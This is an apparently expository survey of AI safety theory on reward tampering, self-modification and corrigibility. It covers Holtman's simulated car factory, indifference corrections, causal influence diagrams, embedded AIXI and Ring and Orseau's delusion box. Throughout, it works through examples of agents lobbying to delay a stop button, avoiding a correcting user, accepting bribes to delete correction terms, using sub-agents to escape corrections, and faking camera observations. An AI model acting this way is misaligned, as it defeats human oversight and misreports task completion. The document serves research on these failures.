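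If the chess agent were realistic, it would leave its utility function alone, because it would predict that changing it would make its later self play worse chess. Theorem 16 still allows it to modify itself if the new policy does equally well, even if that policy would behave badly after histories that never occur. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but ignorant agents also have such a policy, alongside their disastrous ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is harmless, in the sense that it only makes modifications that do equally well.

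The paper concedes that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic value function is defined as the same expected utility that the paper uses to measure performance. It also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions are self-modifications. A real agent would have to learn this, and until it did, it could make the ignorant agent's mistakes. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

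### Goal preservation and its costs

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also work towards it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned his argument into Theorem 16 and found that it holds only if the agent predicts the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. The ignorant agent fails the first condition and the hedonistic agent fails the second. Both may still be superb at maximising their own value functions, so intelligence alone is not enough to produce the drive.

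Where the drive does arise, the realistic agent resists correction even if the designers got its utility function wrong. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what people value, it has an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. Designers add such routines because an agent that never explores can get stuck with a wrong model of the world.

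The unaware planner accepts corrections, but it has drawbacks. Everitt and Hutter note that it has no incentive to improve its own software or hardware, since it gives no weight to the effect on its later policies. It is also easy to hijack, and they think a hijacked goal is usually worse than other accidents. A robot with the wrong goal may keep working against its old one, while a robot that breaks its arm leaves the world roughly as it would have been without the robot.

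Accepting corrections may not be enough to keep an unaware planner under control. If it has built helper agents to carry out parts of its task, each helper has its own reward function, and a correction to the planner's function may not reach them. Unawareness is also easily lost, because an unaware planner does not resist a modification that makes it aware. Once aware, it resists being made unaware again.

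Another approach is to compensate the agent when its reward function changes. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a one-time corrective reward equal to the reward the agent could have expected under the old function minus the reward it can expect under the new one.

In the guard example, the old function would give 1.2 over the last two steps. If the corrected function would give 0.9 per step, or 1.8 over both, the corrective reward is −0.6. If it would give only 0.2 over both steps, the corrective reward is 1.0. An agent that adds up its rewards from whichever function is in place gets 1.8 in total either way, so it has no reason to block the correction or bring it about. Without the corrective reward, it would have an incentive to persuade its designers to install whichever function gives the highest rewards.

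The paper proves that such an agent acts optimally for the old function before the change and for the new one afterwards. But it notes that the arrangement is unstable, because the agent expects to lose nothing by deleting the corrective reward.

### Simulated car factories

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, put a realistic agent in charge of a simulated car factory for 25 steps. The agent predicted its world perfectly by running a copy of the simulator. Its reward function gave it 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the people in this world pressed a button to stop petrol car production. After that, each petrol car reduced its reward by 2. The people would press the button after the sixth step unless the agent lobbied them to wait.

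At each step the agent could build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources for lobbying. Ten petrol cars earned 20 and ten electric cars earned 10, so each step of delay gained the agent 10 before discounting, while each step of lobbying lost it only 2. When lobbying had no effect, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric cars. It lobbied at every level of lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried. When one round of lobbying produced a delay of 1.5 steps or more, the people never pressed the button.

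Holtman's agent lobbied for a slightly different reason from the planner that pays for a guard. The agent's reward function already included the button, so it was lobbying to delay lower rewards rather than to protect the function from change. A correction term like the one in the indifference paper removed this incentive, and the agent stopped lobbying at every level of power shown.

Holtman also tested whether this corrected agent would change its own reward function. At the third step, it could alter the reward for an electric car before the button press. It was indifferent to new values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, because petrol cars, at 2 each, would still earn more. It refused values of 2 or more, which could have led its later self to build electric cars too early. This matches Theorem 16, which predicts that the agent may accept changes that don't affect its performance but not changes that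 would lower it.

The agent did accept a bribe, though, when a visitor offered it free petrol cars to delete its correction term. It refused four cars but accepted six, then went back to lobbying. Theorem 16 does not cover this case, because modification independence fails when somebody in the world pays for modifications. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. This raised the bribe needed to 5,006 cars, but he warns that with a very large penalty, the agent might divert much of its resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, or hand over two cars to anyone who made a barely credible threat to modify the function.

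In a follow-up, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman proves that an agent with a balancing term of this kind always acts as if its present reward function would never change. It therefore plans much like an unaware planner and shares some of its faults. In the earlier simulations, one agent stopped production at the sixth step to improve its petrol line, but the button press that followed prevented it from ever using the improvement.

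The factory simulations also show how sub-agents can escape a correction. The agent could build a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent that either obeyed a stop signal or ignored it. Both versions cost the same, so the agent with the correction term was indifferent between them. Holtman fixed this by adding a large penalty for leaving the factory unable to perform acceptably after a button press. But this penalty would not cover a sub-agent that made only petrol engines, because the reward function counted complete cars.

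These simulations compute what a perfect planner would do in a very small world. They confirm that the incentives follow from the value functions, but they don't test whether a trained system would acquire those incentives.

### Algorithms that learn from experience

A model-free agent does not simulate its later actions, but its learning rule may contain a similar assumption about them. An on-policy algorithm estimates how well the agent will do if it keeps behaving as it does, including its mistakes. An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn from one way of behaving while estimating the value of another, usually the best one available.

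Everitt and Hutter class off-policy algorithms as usually corruption-unaware because these algorithms assume that future actions will be optimal. On-policy algorithms appear to be aware in at least some settings. Their example is A2C in the whisky-and-gold gridworld, a small test environment that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, where drinking whisky makes the agent's later moves mostly random. An on-policy learner can account for the resulting bad moves when it estimates the value of drinking the whisky. Everitt and Hutter were unsure how far this generalises, and asked whether on-policy algorithms might lie somewhere between awareness and unawareness.

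Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied the question more generally. They extended the Markov decision process so that the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose, for instance because a supervisor intervened to prevent something dangerous. They analysed what common reinforcement learning algorithms do in the long run. Some ignore the modifications, while others try to varying degrees to avoid those that reduce reward. A developer who wants an agent that doesn't learn to get around its supervisor can therefore choose an algorithm that ignores modifications. The choice also affects how the agent responds to damaging itself, so an algorithm that suits supervision may not suit a robot that can break its own computer.

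### Planners that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the result fails for an agent that only comes close. They call an agent an $\varepsilon$-optimiser if the expected value of its choice is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best available. If such an agent can modify itself, then after $t$ steps its expected loss compared with its original policy may be as large as

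$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so the agent can accept it as long as this discounted loss is no more than $\varepsilon$. The second term is the most that any agent could lose.

For example, take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, in a world where good work earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. The agent could install a policy that works perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing. Measured from the start, this reduces the total by less than 0.01, which is within the permitted error. But by step 67 the agent has lost all the reward it could still have earned. An $\varepsilon$-optimiser that could not modify itself would choose again at step 67, and would again come within 0.01 of the best choice.

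Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that optimise perfectly but have flawed knowledge. These agents' losses do not grow with time, because they never make a modification that they rate as harmful.

| Imperfection | Largest loss | With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to $\varepsilon$ below the best, after $t$ steps | $\min\left(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\ 1/(1-\gamma)\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 0.10 at step 23, 10 from step 67 |
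| Utility function wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 |
| Probabilities of observations wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | 1.65 |

An agent that discounts the future too steeply also has a fixed limit on its loss, which depends only on the discount factor it uses and the correct one. When an agent has all four faults, the limit on its loss is the sum of the four separate limits, and only the limit for imperfect choices grows with time.

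How serious this is depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers value later rewards that much less, the agent never loses more than $\varepsilon$ by their standards. But designers often discount because it makes planning tractable, and they may care a great deal about what the agent is doing at step 67. A discount factor closer to 1 slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With an error of one thousandth of the maximum value, the guarantee runs out at step 67 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and after nearly 700 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

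Tětek and colleagues' limits describe the worst case, so an agent may decline less. They prove that the limit for imperfect choices is nearly exact, since some agents come within a factor of $\gamma$ of it. Their agent can modify itself freely and does not reason explicitly about its own errors, though they doubt that such reasoning would help if it were subject to the same errors. Their model also gives people no way to correct the agent. Regular corrections might stop the decline, but a corruption-aware planner has an incentive to resist them.

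## The assumptions about cause and effect

Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved their theorems about self-modification under one broad assumption, modification independence. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues represented much the same agents as graphs of cause and effect, which let them split the assumption into three narrower ones. Each corresponds to arrows missing from the graph, so a designer can check it against a particular system.

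### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions and diamonds for the utilities it tries to maximise. Circles stand for anything else that can vary, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

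The designer gives each circle and diamond a probability distribution that depends only on the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The agent chooses a policy to maximise the expected sum of the utilities, and the policy can use only the information that the dotted arrows provide. In a Markov decision process, for example, the action $a_1$ has an arrow to the state $s_2$, which has arrows to the reward $r_2$ and the next state $s_3$. If the agent doesn't know the reward rule, the diagram gains a circle for the rule, with an arrow to every reward but no information link to any decision. The agent then needs information links from earlier states, actions and rewards to work out the rule.

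Everitt and colleagues use two rules to read incentives from a diagram. The first is that influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from a decision to a utility. Otherwise, either the agent cannot affect the variable or the variable cannot affect the agent's utility.

The other rule applies when every path from a variable to a utility passes through the agent's own later decisions. The agent can then gain only by making the variable more informative about something else. Suppose a delivery robot can switch on its headlights before it photographs a junction. The photograph affects the delivery only through the turn the robot takes next. The robot gains from a clearer photograph, but not from one that falsely shows an open road.

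A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. An arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, and with some probabilities it doesn't. Even if the effect is real, the agent may not gain by exploiting it. In the earlier example of an agent that could break into its reward program, breaking in was the better plan with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the worse one with $\gamma = 0.8$, yet the diagram is the same in both cases. A missing arrow is a much stronger claim, because it means that one variable has no direct effect on another in any circumstances the model covers.

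The diagrams also assume an agent that already knows what kind of problem it faces, through its design or earlier training. In their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this view gives little prominence to problems caused by limited reasoning power or by inputs that fool an imperfect system. A system that damages or modifies itself until it no longer pursues goals is also hard to represent in a diagram.

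### Rocks and diamonds with changeable rewards

To illustrate the rules, Everitt and colleagues add a user and two reward settings to their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \theta^{\mathrm{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta^{\mathrm{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

Each setting is either 1 or −1 and has its own square on the grid. It flips whenever the agent stands on that square. The agent starts with settings that reward rocks and penalise diamonds. When it visits the user's square, the user sets diamonds to 1 and rocks to −1, as the designers intend. The designers assume that the agent will not avoid the user or step on the squares that hold the settings.

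| Agent | Final settings | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward-signal optimiser | Rocks 1, diamonds 1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Corruption-aware simulation optimiser | Rocks 1, diamonds −1 | Rocks |
| Corruption-unaware simulation optimiser | Rocks −1, diamonds 1 | Diamonds |

The standard agent adds up the signals it will receive, so it does best when both kinds of object earn 1.

The aware agent scores the whole future with its initial settings, which subtract 1 for every diamond in the goal area. It predicts that it would start gathering diamonds after meeting the user, so it takes a route that avoids the user. It also leaves the diamond setting alone, because with both settings at 1 it would later bring in diamonds as well as rocks.

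The unaware agent also plans at first to gather rocks, but it assumes that it will stick to this plan whatever happens to the settings. The user's square lies on the shortest path from the starting square to the rocks and diamonds, and the agent has no reason to detour. It crosses the square, the user corrects the settings, and the agent plans with the corrected settings at the next step.

Only the unaware agent does the intended task, partly because of where the user is standing. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks. If a setting's square lay on its shortest route, it would flip the setting regardless of the consequences. A late correction can also waste work, because an agent that has spent several steps pushing rocks into the goal area may have to push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues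 call such behaviour time-inconsistent, so they call aware planners TI-considering and unaware ones TI-ignoring.

### Three claims and their missing arrows

Claim 1 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The diagram contains the path $a_1 \to \theta_2 \to r_2$, where $\theta_2$ is the reward function's settings at step 2, so the agent's first action can raise its reward by changing those settings. Claim 1 is worded with "may" because a path shows only that an incentive is possible. In the gridworld, the agent does have this incentive.

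For the aware planner, Everitt and colleagues treat each time step as a separate agent, because each decision may serve a different reward function. Agent 1 values the state $s_3$ at $R(s_3;\theta_1)$, but agent 2 chooses $a_2$ to suit $\theta_2$. Agent 1 can therefore affect its own score through the path

$$a_1 \to \theta_2 \to a_2 \to s_3 \to R(s_3;\theta_1).$$

$\theta_2$ can affect agent 1's scores only through agent 2's decision, so agent 1 can use $\theta_2$ only to influence agent 2, and it does best if agent 2 shares its aims. Claim 2 is that, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal an aware planner may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function counts as preserved, even if its code changes, as long as every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one. The agent would therefore have no incentive to prevent a change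 that doubled every reward.

In the diagram for the unaware planner, a single agent makes all the decisions with $\theta_1$, and no path leads from $\theta_2$ to any of its scores. Claim 3, which needs only two of the assumptions, is that such a planner has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

| Assumption | Missing arrow | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function is private | From the reward function to later states | 2 and 3 |
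| The reward function is uninformative about state transitions | From the intended reward function to states | 2 |
| The reward function is state-based | From a later reward function to the score that the current one gives | 2 and 3 |

**Private.** A reward function is private if it can affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails when someone else can read the function and respond to it. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Suppose a trading partner inspects the agent's code and will work with the agent only if the code gives weight to the partner's profits. If the current function gives 0.6 to the states reached through the partnership and 0.2 to those reached by working alone, even a simulation optimiser may have a reason to rewrite the function.

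An aware planner would anticipate that its later self will really care about the partner's profits. An unaware planner might expect to ignore those profits after winning the partner over, but it would be wrong. In Holtman's car factory, a visitor offered free cars for deleting a correction term, which created the same kind of causal arrow from the reward function to the state of the world.

No reward function on a physical computer is perfectly private, because different code may use different amounts of electricity. In practice, these effects matter only if they are large enough to be worth exploiting.

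**Uninformative.** Once the agent knows the present state and its action, its present and past reward functions must tell it nothing more about the next state:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The user's corrections reflect what they want. If the user's wishes affect what happens in the world, the corrections carry information about future states. An aware planner may then have a reason to modify its reward function just to see how the user reacts. For example, an office robot that doesn't know whether its user is about to move out could start rewarding itself for throwing away cardboard boxes. If the user rushes to reverse the change, the robot learns that a move is likely and can plan for it. An unaware planner gains nothing from this experiment because it plans as if its future decisions will not depend on later reward functions.

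This assumption is hard to meet around people. Everitt and colleagues note that other researchers have used the state of the world to infer what reward function users intend, which can work only if people's wishes affect that state. If the agent has to learn how its world works, the causal diagram must also have no arrow in either direction between the world's unknown rules and the reward function, and the two must have no common cause.

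The **state-based** assumption is that the current reward function scores a future step only by the state at that step, and not by which reward function the agent will have by then. Holtman's penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function breaks this assumption and gives the agent a direct reason to protect the function. The system administrator that gets credit for updating every program, including its reward program, has a direct reason to change that program. Even an unaware planner would have these incentives. Unlike the other two assumptions, this one is largely under the designers' control, since they write the reward function.

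Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy the three assumptions. They recommend judging case by case how badly each assumption fails and what the consequences would be.

### The agents as pseudo-code

In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues write out seven algorithms. The standard agent starts with a model that predicts future reward signals from the current state and a policy. For every possible policy, it calculates the expected sum of the signals, then takes the first action of the policy with the highest sum. The unaware simulation optimiser runs the same loop, but its model predicts states instead of signals, and it adds up the scores $R(s_i;\theta_t)$, so it never has to predict a later reward function.

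The aware planner has to predict states and reward settings together. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each combination of state and settings, it finds the best action under those settings, given the choices it has already worked out for later steps. The value of an action at step $k$ is

$$Q^*(s_k,\theta_k,a_k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=k+1}^{m} R(s_i;\theta_k) \,\Big|\, s_k,\theta_k,a_k,\pi^*_{k+1:m}\Big].$$

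Each later choice in $\pi^*_{k+1:m}$ suits the settings in place at that step, while $\theta_k$ scores all the results. In the gridworld, the two settings have four combinations, so the algorithm must work through four times as many cases as with a fixed reward function. It finds that an agent with the user's settings would gather diamonds, and when it reaches the first step, it counts those diamonds as losses.

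The pseudo-code makes the definitions precise, but it is not a practical way to build an agent. Even ten states and four actions give $4^{10}$, or about a million, ways to assign an action to each state.

Two of the other algorithms are for agents that learn their reward function. The first scores each simulated future using everything the agent would learn from people along the way. Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer may be tempted to use the agent's current best guess instead, which would make the agent an unaware planner. The second uses the reward function the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The last two algorithms are unaware simulation optimisers that score histories or the agent's beliefs instead of states.

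### Time steps and channels

These diagrams all divide time into steps and let the agent act and observe only through fixed channels. Everitt and colleagues think that dividing continuous time into fine enough steps should make little difference. But the order of events within a step matters, because simulation optimisation requires the current reward function to be in place before the agent chooses. Choosing takes time on a real computer, and if the planning calculation could alter the memory holding the reward function while still using it, the guarantee would no longer apply.

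Everitt and Hutter add that subtle errors may arise if the agent's idea of a time step, an action or an observation differs from its designers'. They also ask why a clever agent wouldn't build itself new channels for observing and acting. With a second camera and a second arm, it could pursue its own plans while feeding pictures that satisfy the reward function to its original camera.

Their answer is action-observation grounding, which restricts the agent's search to policies of the form

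$$\pi : (\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^* \to \mathcal{A}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of original actions and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of original percepts, each containing an observation and possibly a reward. The asterisk means that the policy can respond to a history of any finite length. Every policy the agent considers receives percepts and sends actions through the original channels. The agent therefore does not consider a policy that reads a new camera directly, even if that policy would score well.

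The Bayesian agents in Everitt and Hutter's theory have this property by definition. A practical system may or may not have it, because the process that builds or runs the system may not stay within the boundary its designers had in mind. As a warning, Everitt and Hutter cite a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell, in which an optimisation process designing a radio controller found an unexpected solution outside the intended setup.

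Even perfect grounding gives only partial protection. The agent can still use its original arm to put a picture in front of its original camera. It can also use that arm to build another machine with its own camera and arm, since building the machine takes only original actions.

### AIXI inside its world

AIXI satisfies the grounding condition, but it still reasons as if it were outside its world. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. The radiation acts through a side channel, a route into the agent that bypasses its percepts. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms because each time it would plan to behave properly. Like an unaware planner, it assumes that it alone will choose its later actions.

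One possible remedy is to make the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses the most direct version, called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only its percepts, whereas joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. But AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so there may not be one that correctly describes AIXI's own behaviour.

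This can spoil joint AIXI's predictions even in a very simple world that repeats each action back to the agent as its next percept. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of percepts shrinks towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's probability stays above a fixed positive level. A standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic world, but it isn't known whether this also works for random worlds. The failure requires an unlucky sequence of actions, and it isn't known whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

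Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI avoids this difficulty with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that lets an agent reason about machines as powerful as itself. Its own behaviour then falls within its hypotheses, so the usual results about Bayesian learning apply. After a history $h$, it takes the action $a_t$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^k r_k \,\Big|\, h, a_t\Big].$$

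The agent optimises only its next action and predicts the later ones as it would predict anything else. If its actions tend to go wrong in radioactive rooms, it can learn this and stay out. It copes less well with a side channel that always swaps two actions, because it selects the action it wants carried out. An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter handles the swap by recalculating which actions it meant to take and treating any difference between those and the actions carried out as an effect of the environment.

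Self-reflective AIXI's formula also has no "do" operator, so the agent treats its action as evidence. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which it was likely to take that action. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. The rules for causal influence diagrams cover only what an action causes.

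The difference shows up when an agent meets a copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a game in which each of two identical agents does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that considers only the effects of its choice betrays its copy. An agent that predicts its own actions together with the rest of the world can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this inference is natural because a world containing similar agents has a shorter description and so starts with a higher weight.

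The evidential reasoning that can lead copies of an agent to cooperate could also create an incentive for corruption that the graphical rules would miss. Suppose two copies of a reward-signal optimiser can each overwrite the other's reward but not their own. Overwriting lowers an agent's own reward by 0.1 and raises the other's by 0.5. No directed path leads from an agent's overwriting to a gain in its own reward, so an agent that considers only the effects of its action would not overwrite. An evidential agent that is certain its copy will make the same choice expects to gain 0.4, so it overwrites.

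An agent that has to predict its own behaviour may also trust itself too little. In an example Wyeth calls "sink or swim", an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. If staying put is worth 0.5, reaching the island 1 and drowning 0, the agent jumps only if it thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to swim. An agent that starts out less confident never jumps, so it never learns that it would have swum. Ordinary AIXI assumes it will carry out its plan, so it would jump if it knew it could swim. The same assumption prevents it from reasoning about radiation corrupting its actions.

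Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. Everitt, Filan and colleagues' guarantee for realistic agents does not replace the theorem, because it assumes that the agent already knows how its later self will behave.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's most extreme model removes the boundary between agent and environment. The agent is a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its universe. It has no fixed channels, so action-observation grounding can't be stated. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

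Predicting its own actions does not remove an agent's incentive to corrupt its reward. Self-reflective AIXI still adds up the signals $r_k$, so it has a reason to avoid a room where radiation makes it earn less reward. For the same reason, it has an incentive to enter a room where radiation permanently sets its reward to the maximum.

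## Corrupted observations

Simulation optimisation removes the incentive to forge reward signals or replace the reward function, but not the incentive to fake observations. The current reward function scores a simulated future by what the agent would observe in it, so a fake picture of a finished job gets the same score as a real one if the two look the same.

Suppose the agent in the three-step example can also tape a picture of the perfectly finished job over its camera. The work goes undone, just as it does when the agent rewrites its reward function. But the current reward function receives only the picture and gives it 1 at each step, so taping up the picture scores 3.0 and working scores 1.8. A simulation optimiser therefore tapes up the picture. A reward-signal optimiser does too, because the intact reward function will send it three signals of 1.

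Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They count virtual reality as a real case of corrupted observations, since people build it partly to fool their brains into finding their surroundings more interesting.

### Why the camera is harder to fix than the reward function

Everitt and colleagues write the observation as

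$$o_t = O(s_t;\theta^O_t),$$

where $\theta^O_t$ stands for whatever affects how the state appears in the observation, such as a picture on the lens. Designers expect some variation here, because a robot's view changes whenever it turns its head. The agent corrupts its observations when it pushes $\theta^O_t$ outside the range they intended. Not every unplanned change is harmful, though. Majha and colleagues point out that an agent might alter its observation process in a way that happens to improve the data it collects.

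Claim 6 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to corrupt its observations. The diagram contains the path

$$a_1 \to \theta^O_2 \to o_2 \to r_2.$$

No later reward function lies on this path, so scoring every step with the current one leaves the path open.

Everitt and colleagues note that the link from the world to the camera's picture is much harder for the agent to query than its reward function. The reward function is a program that the agent can run on any simulated input, while the link takes the world itself as input. Even a perfect copy of the current camera would not help if the agent held a picture in front of the lens, because the camera would show that picture. They therefore define this kind of corruption by how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task, such as whether the floor is clean.

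In their gridworld for this problem, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as it moves. To get the most reward, the agent fills all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then goes to look at the goal area.

### The delusion box

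Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced the delusion box to study this behaviour in agents modelled on AIXI. At each step the agent sends out a pair $a_t = (d_t, a^e_t)$. The ordinary action $a^e_t$ goes to an inner environment, which returns an observation $o^e_t$. The other part, $d_t$, is a program that the box runs on this observation before the agent receives it:

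$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident of this as their arguments require. They compare four agents that plan the same way but have different utility functions and discounting.

| Agent | What it maximises | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
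| Reinforcement-learning | Reward signals, which arrive as part of its observations | Replaces every reward with 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Plays itself the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Plays itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it will have learned about its environment by a later time | Does not use it consistently |

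For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing and $\bar r$ its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box by the time that

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work brings 0.6 per step, the threshold is about 71 per cent.

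The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If the fake sequence takes $n$ steps and the real route takes $l$ steps, the agent uses the box when $P$ is above $2^{\,n-l}$. For a fake sequence of 3 steps and a real route of 10, the threshold is below 1 per cent.

The prediction-seeking agent makes fewer mistakes in learning that there is some kind of box than in learning everything about its environment. Once it is confident enough that the box exists, it can use the box to feed itself a constant picture and never make another prediction mistake, whereas it would keep making mistakes if it observed the real world.

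The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim. It starts with many hypotheses about its environment and tries to rule out as many as possible. Observations that it wrote itself contain no information about the inner environment, so using the box would stop it from learning.

Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments rather than as theorems. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows how its environment works when it plans, and it rules out only consistent use of the box. They expect similar behavior from an agent that has to learn how its environment works, and suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that values only knowledge has no reason to clean a floor unless it would learn something by cleaning it, so designers who want clean floors need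 another remedy.

### Sharing observations with the reward function

An agent that fakes its own observations may no longer see what is going on around it. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent avoids this because its delusion box can replace the reward and leave everything else it observes unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations of the world, so they can no longer see it.

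Blindness matters if something in the world threatens the agent. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can read and overwrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. The box already provides the maximum reward, so the best reinforcement-learning agent can lose reward only by losing its code, and it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. A prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it needs real observations to stay safe but may fail to predict them.

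Everitt and colleagues conclude more generally that if the agent and its reward function share observations, $o_t$ affects later rewards through the agent's own decisions, along the path $o_t \to a_t \to r_{t+1}$. Faking an observation may therefore lead to worse decisions. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fake that camera's picture without losing any information it needs.

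In the three-step example, suppose that after each step there is a probability $c$ that somebody takes the picture down, and that all later steps then score 0.1. With a shared camera, the agent cannot see the person coming, so the expected total for faking is

$$0.3 + 0.9\left(1 + (1-c) + (1-c)^2\right).$$

Working is better only if $c$ is above about 54 per cent. With a second camera, the agent might see the person in time to lock the door and get the full 3.0. Sharing a camera therefore weakens the incentive but often doesn't remove it.

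### Experiments with AIXIjs

In two versions of the blue-tile experiments by Majha and colleagues, the agent can corrupt its observations. The experiments ran on AIXIjs, an open-source JavaScript platform whose agents plan by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling many possible futures. The dispenser gives reward with a set probability when the agent steps on it. The agent loses a little reward when it moves and more when it bumps into a wall. It starts with information about the whole layout except the dispenser's location.

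AIXIjs already had the version that corrupts the reward signal. Majha and colleagues added the other three.

| What the tile corrupts | Effect after the agent steps on it |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Every signal is the largest number the program handles safely |
| Reward function | Every state earns the maximum reward |
| Observation signal | The agent appears to be surrounded by dispensers that always pay |
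| Observation function | Every square appears to contain such a dispenser |

They predicted from their causal diagrams that the agent would have an incentive to use the tile in all four cases, and the simulated agents did use it in each. The prediction for the two observation cases depends on the reward being calculated from observations rather than directly from the state.

These experiments illustrate the theory rather than measure how often agents behave this way. Majha and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the share in which the agent used the tile. All the agents maximised predicted reward, so the experiments tested none of the remedies. Majha and colleagues discuss agents that corrupt their own beliefs but did not simulate any such agents.

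### Rewards based on the whole history

One possible remedy is a reward function that takes the full history of actions and observations as input. A single picture of a clean floor may be ambiguous, but the history also shows whether the robot drove the vacuum cleaner around the room or reached for the tape.

Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids the problem of corrupted observations. The proof uses the function described for observation-utility maximisation, which gives a reward only as long as every action is the one the policy would take. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, this function would reward an agent that takes one step up, moves right and then stops.

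The proof has little practical use because the designers would need to know the policy before they could write the reward function. If they knew it, they could program the agent to follow it. Designers normally use a reward function because they can recognise a finished task without knowing the best way to do it.

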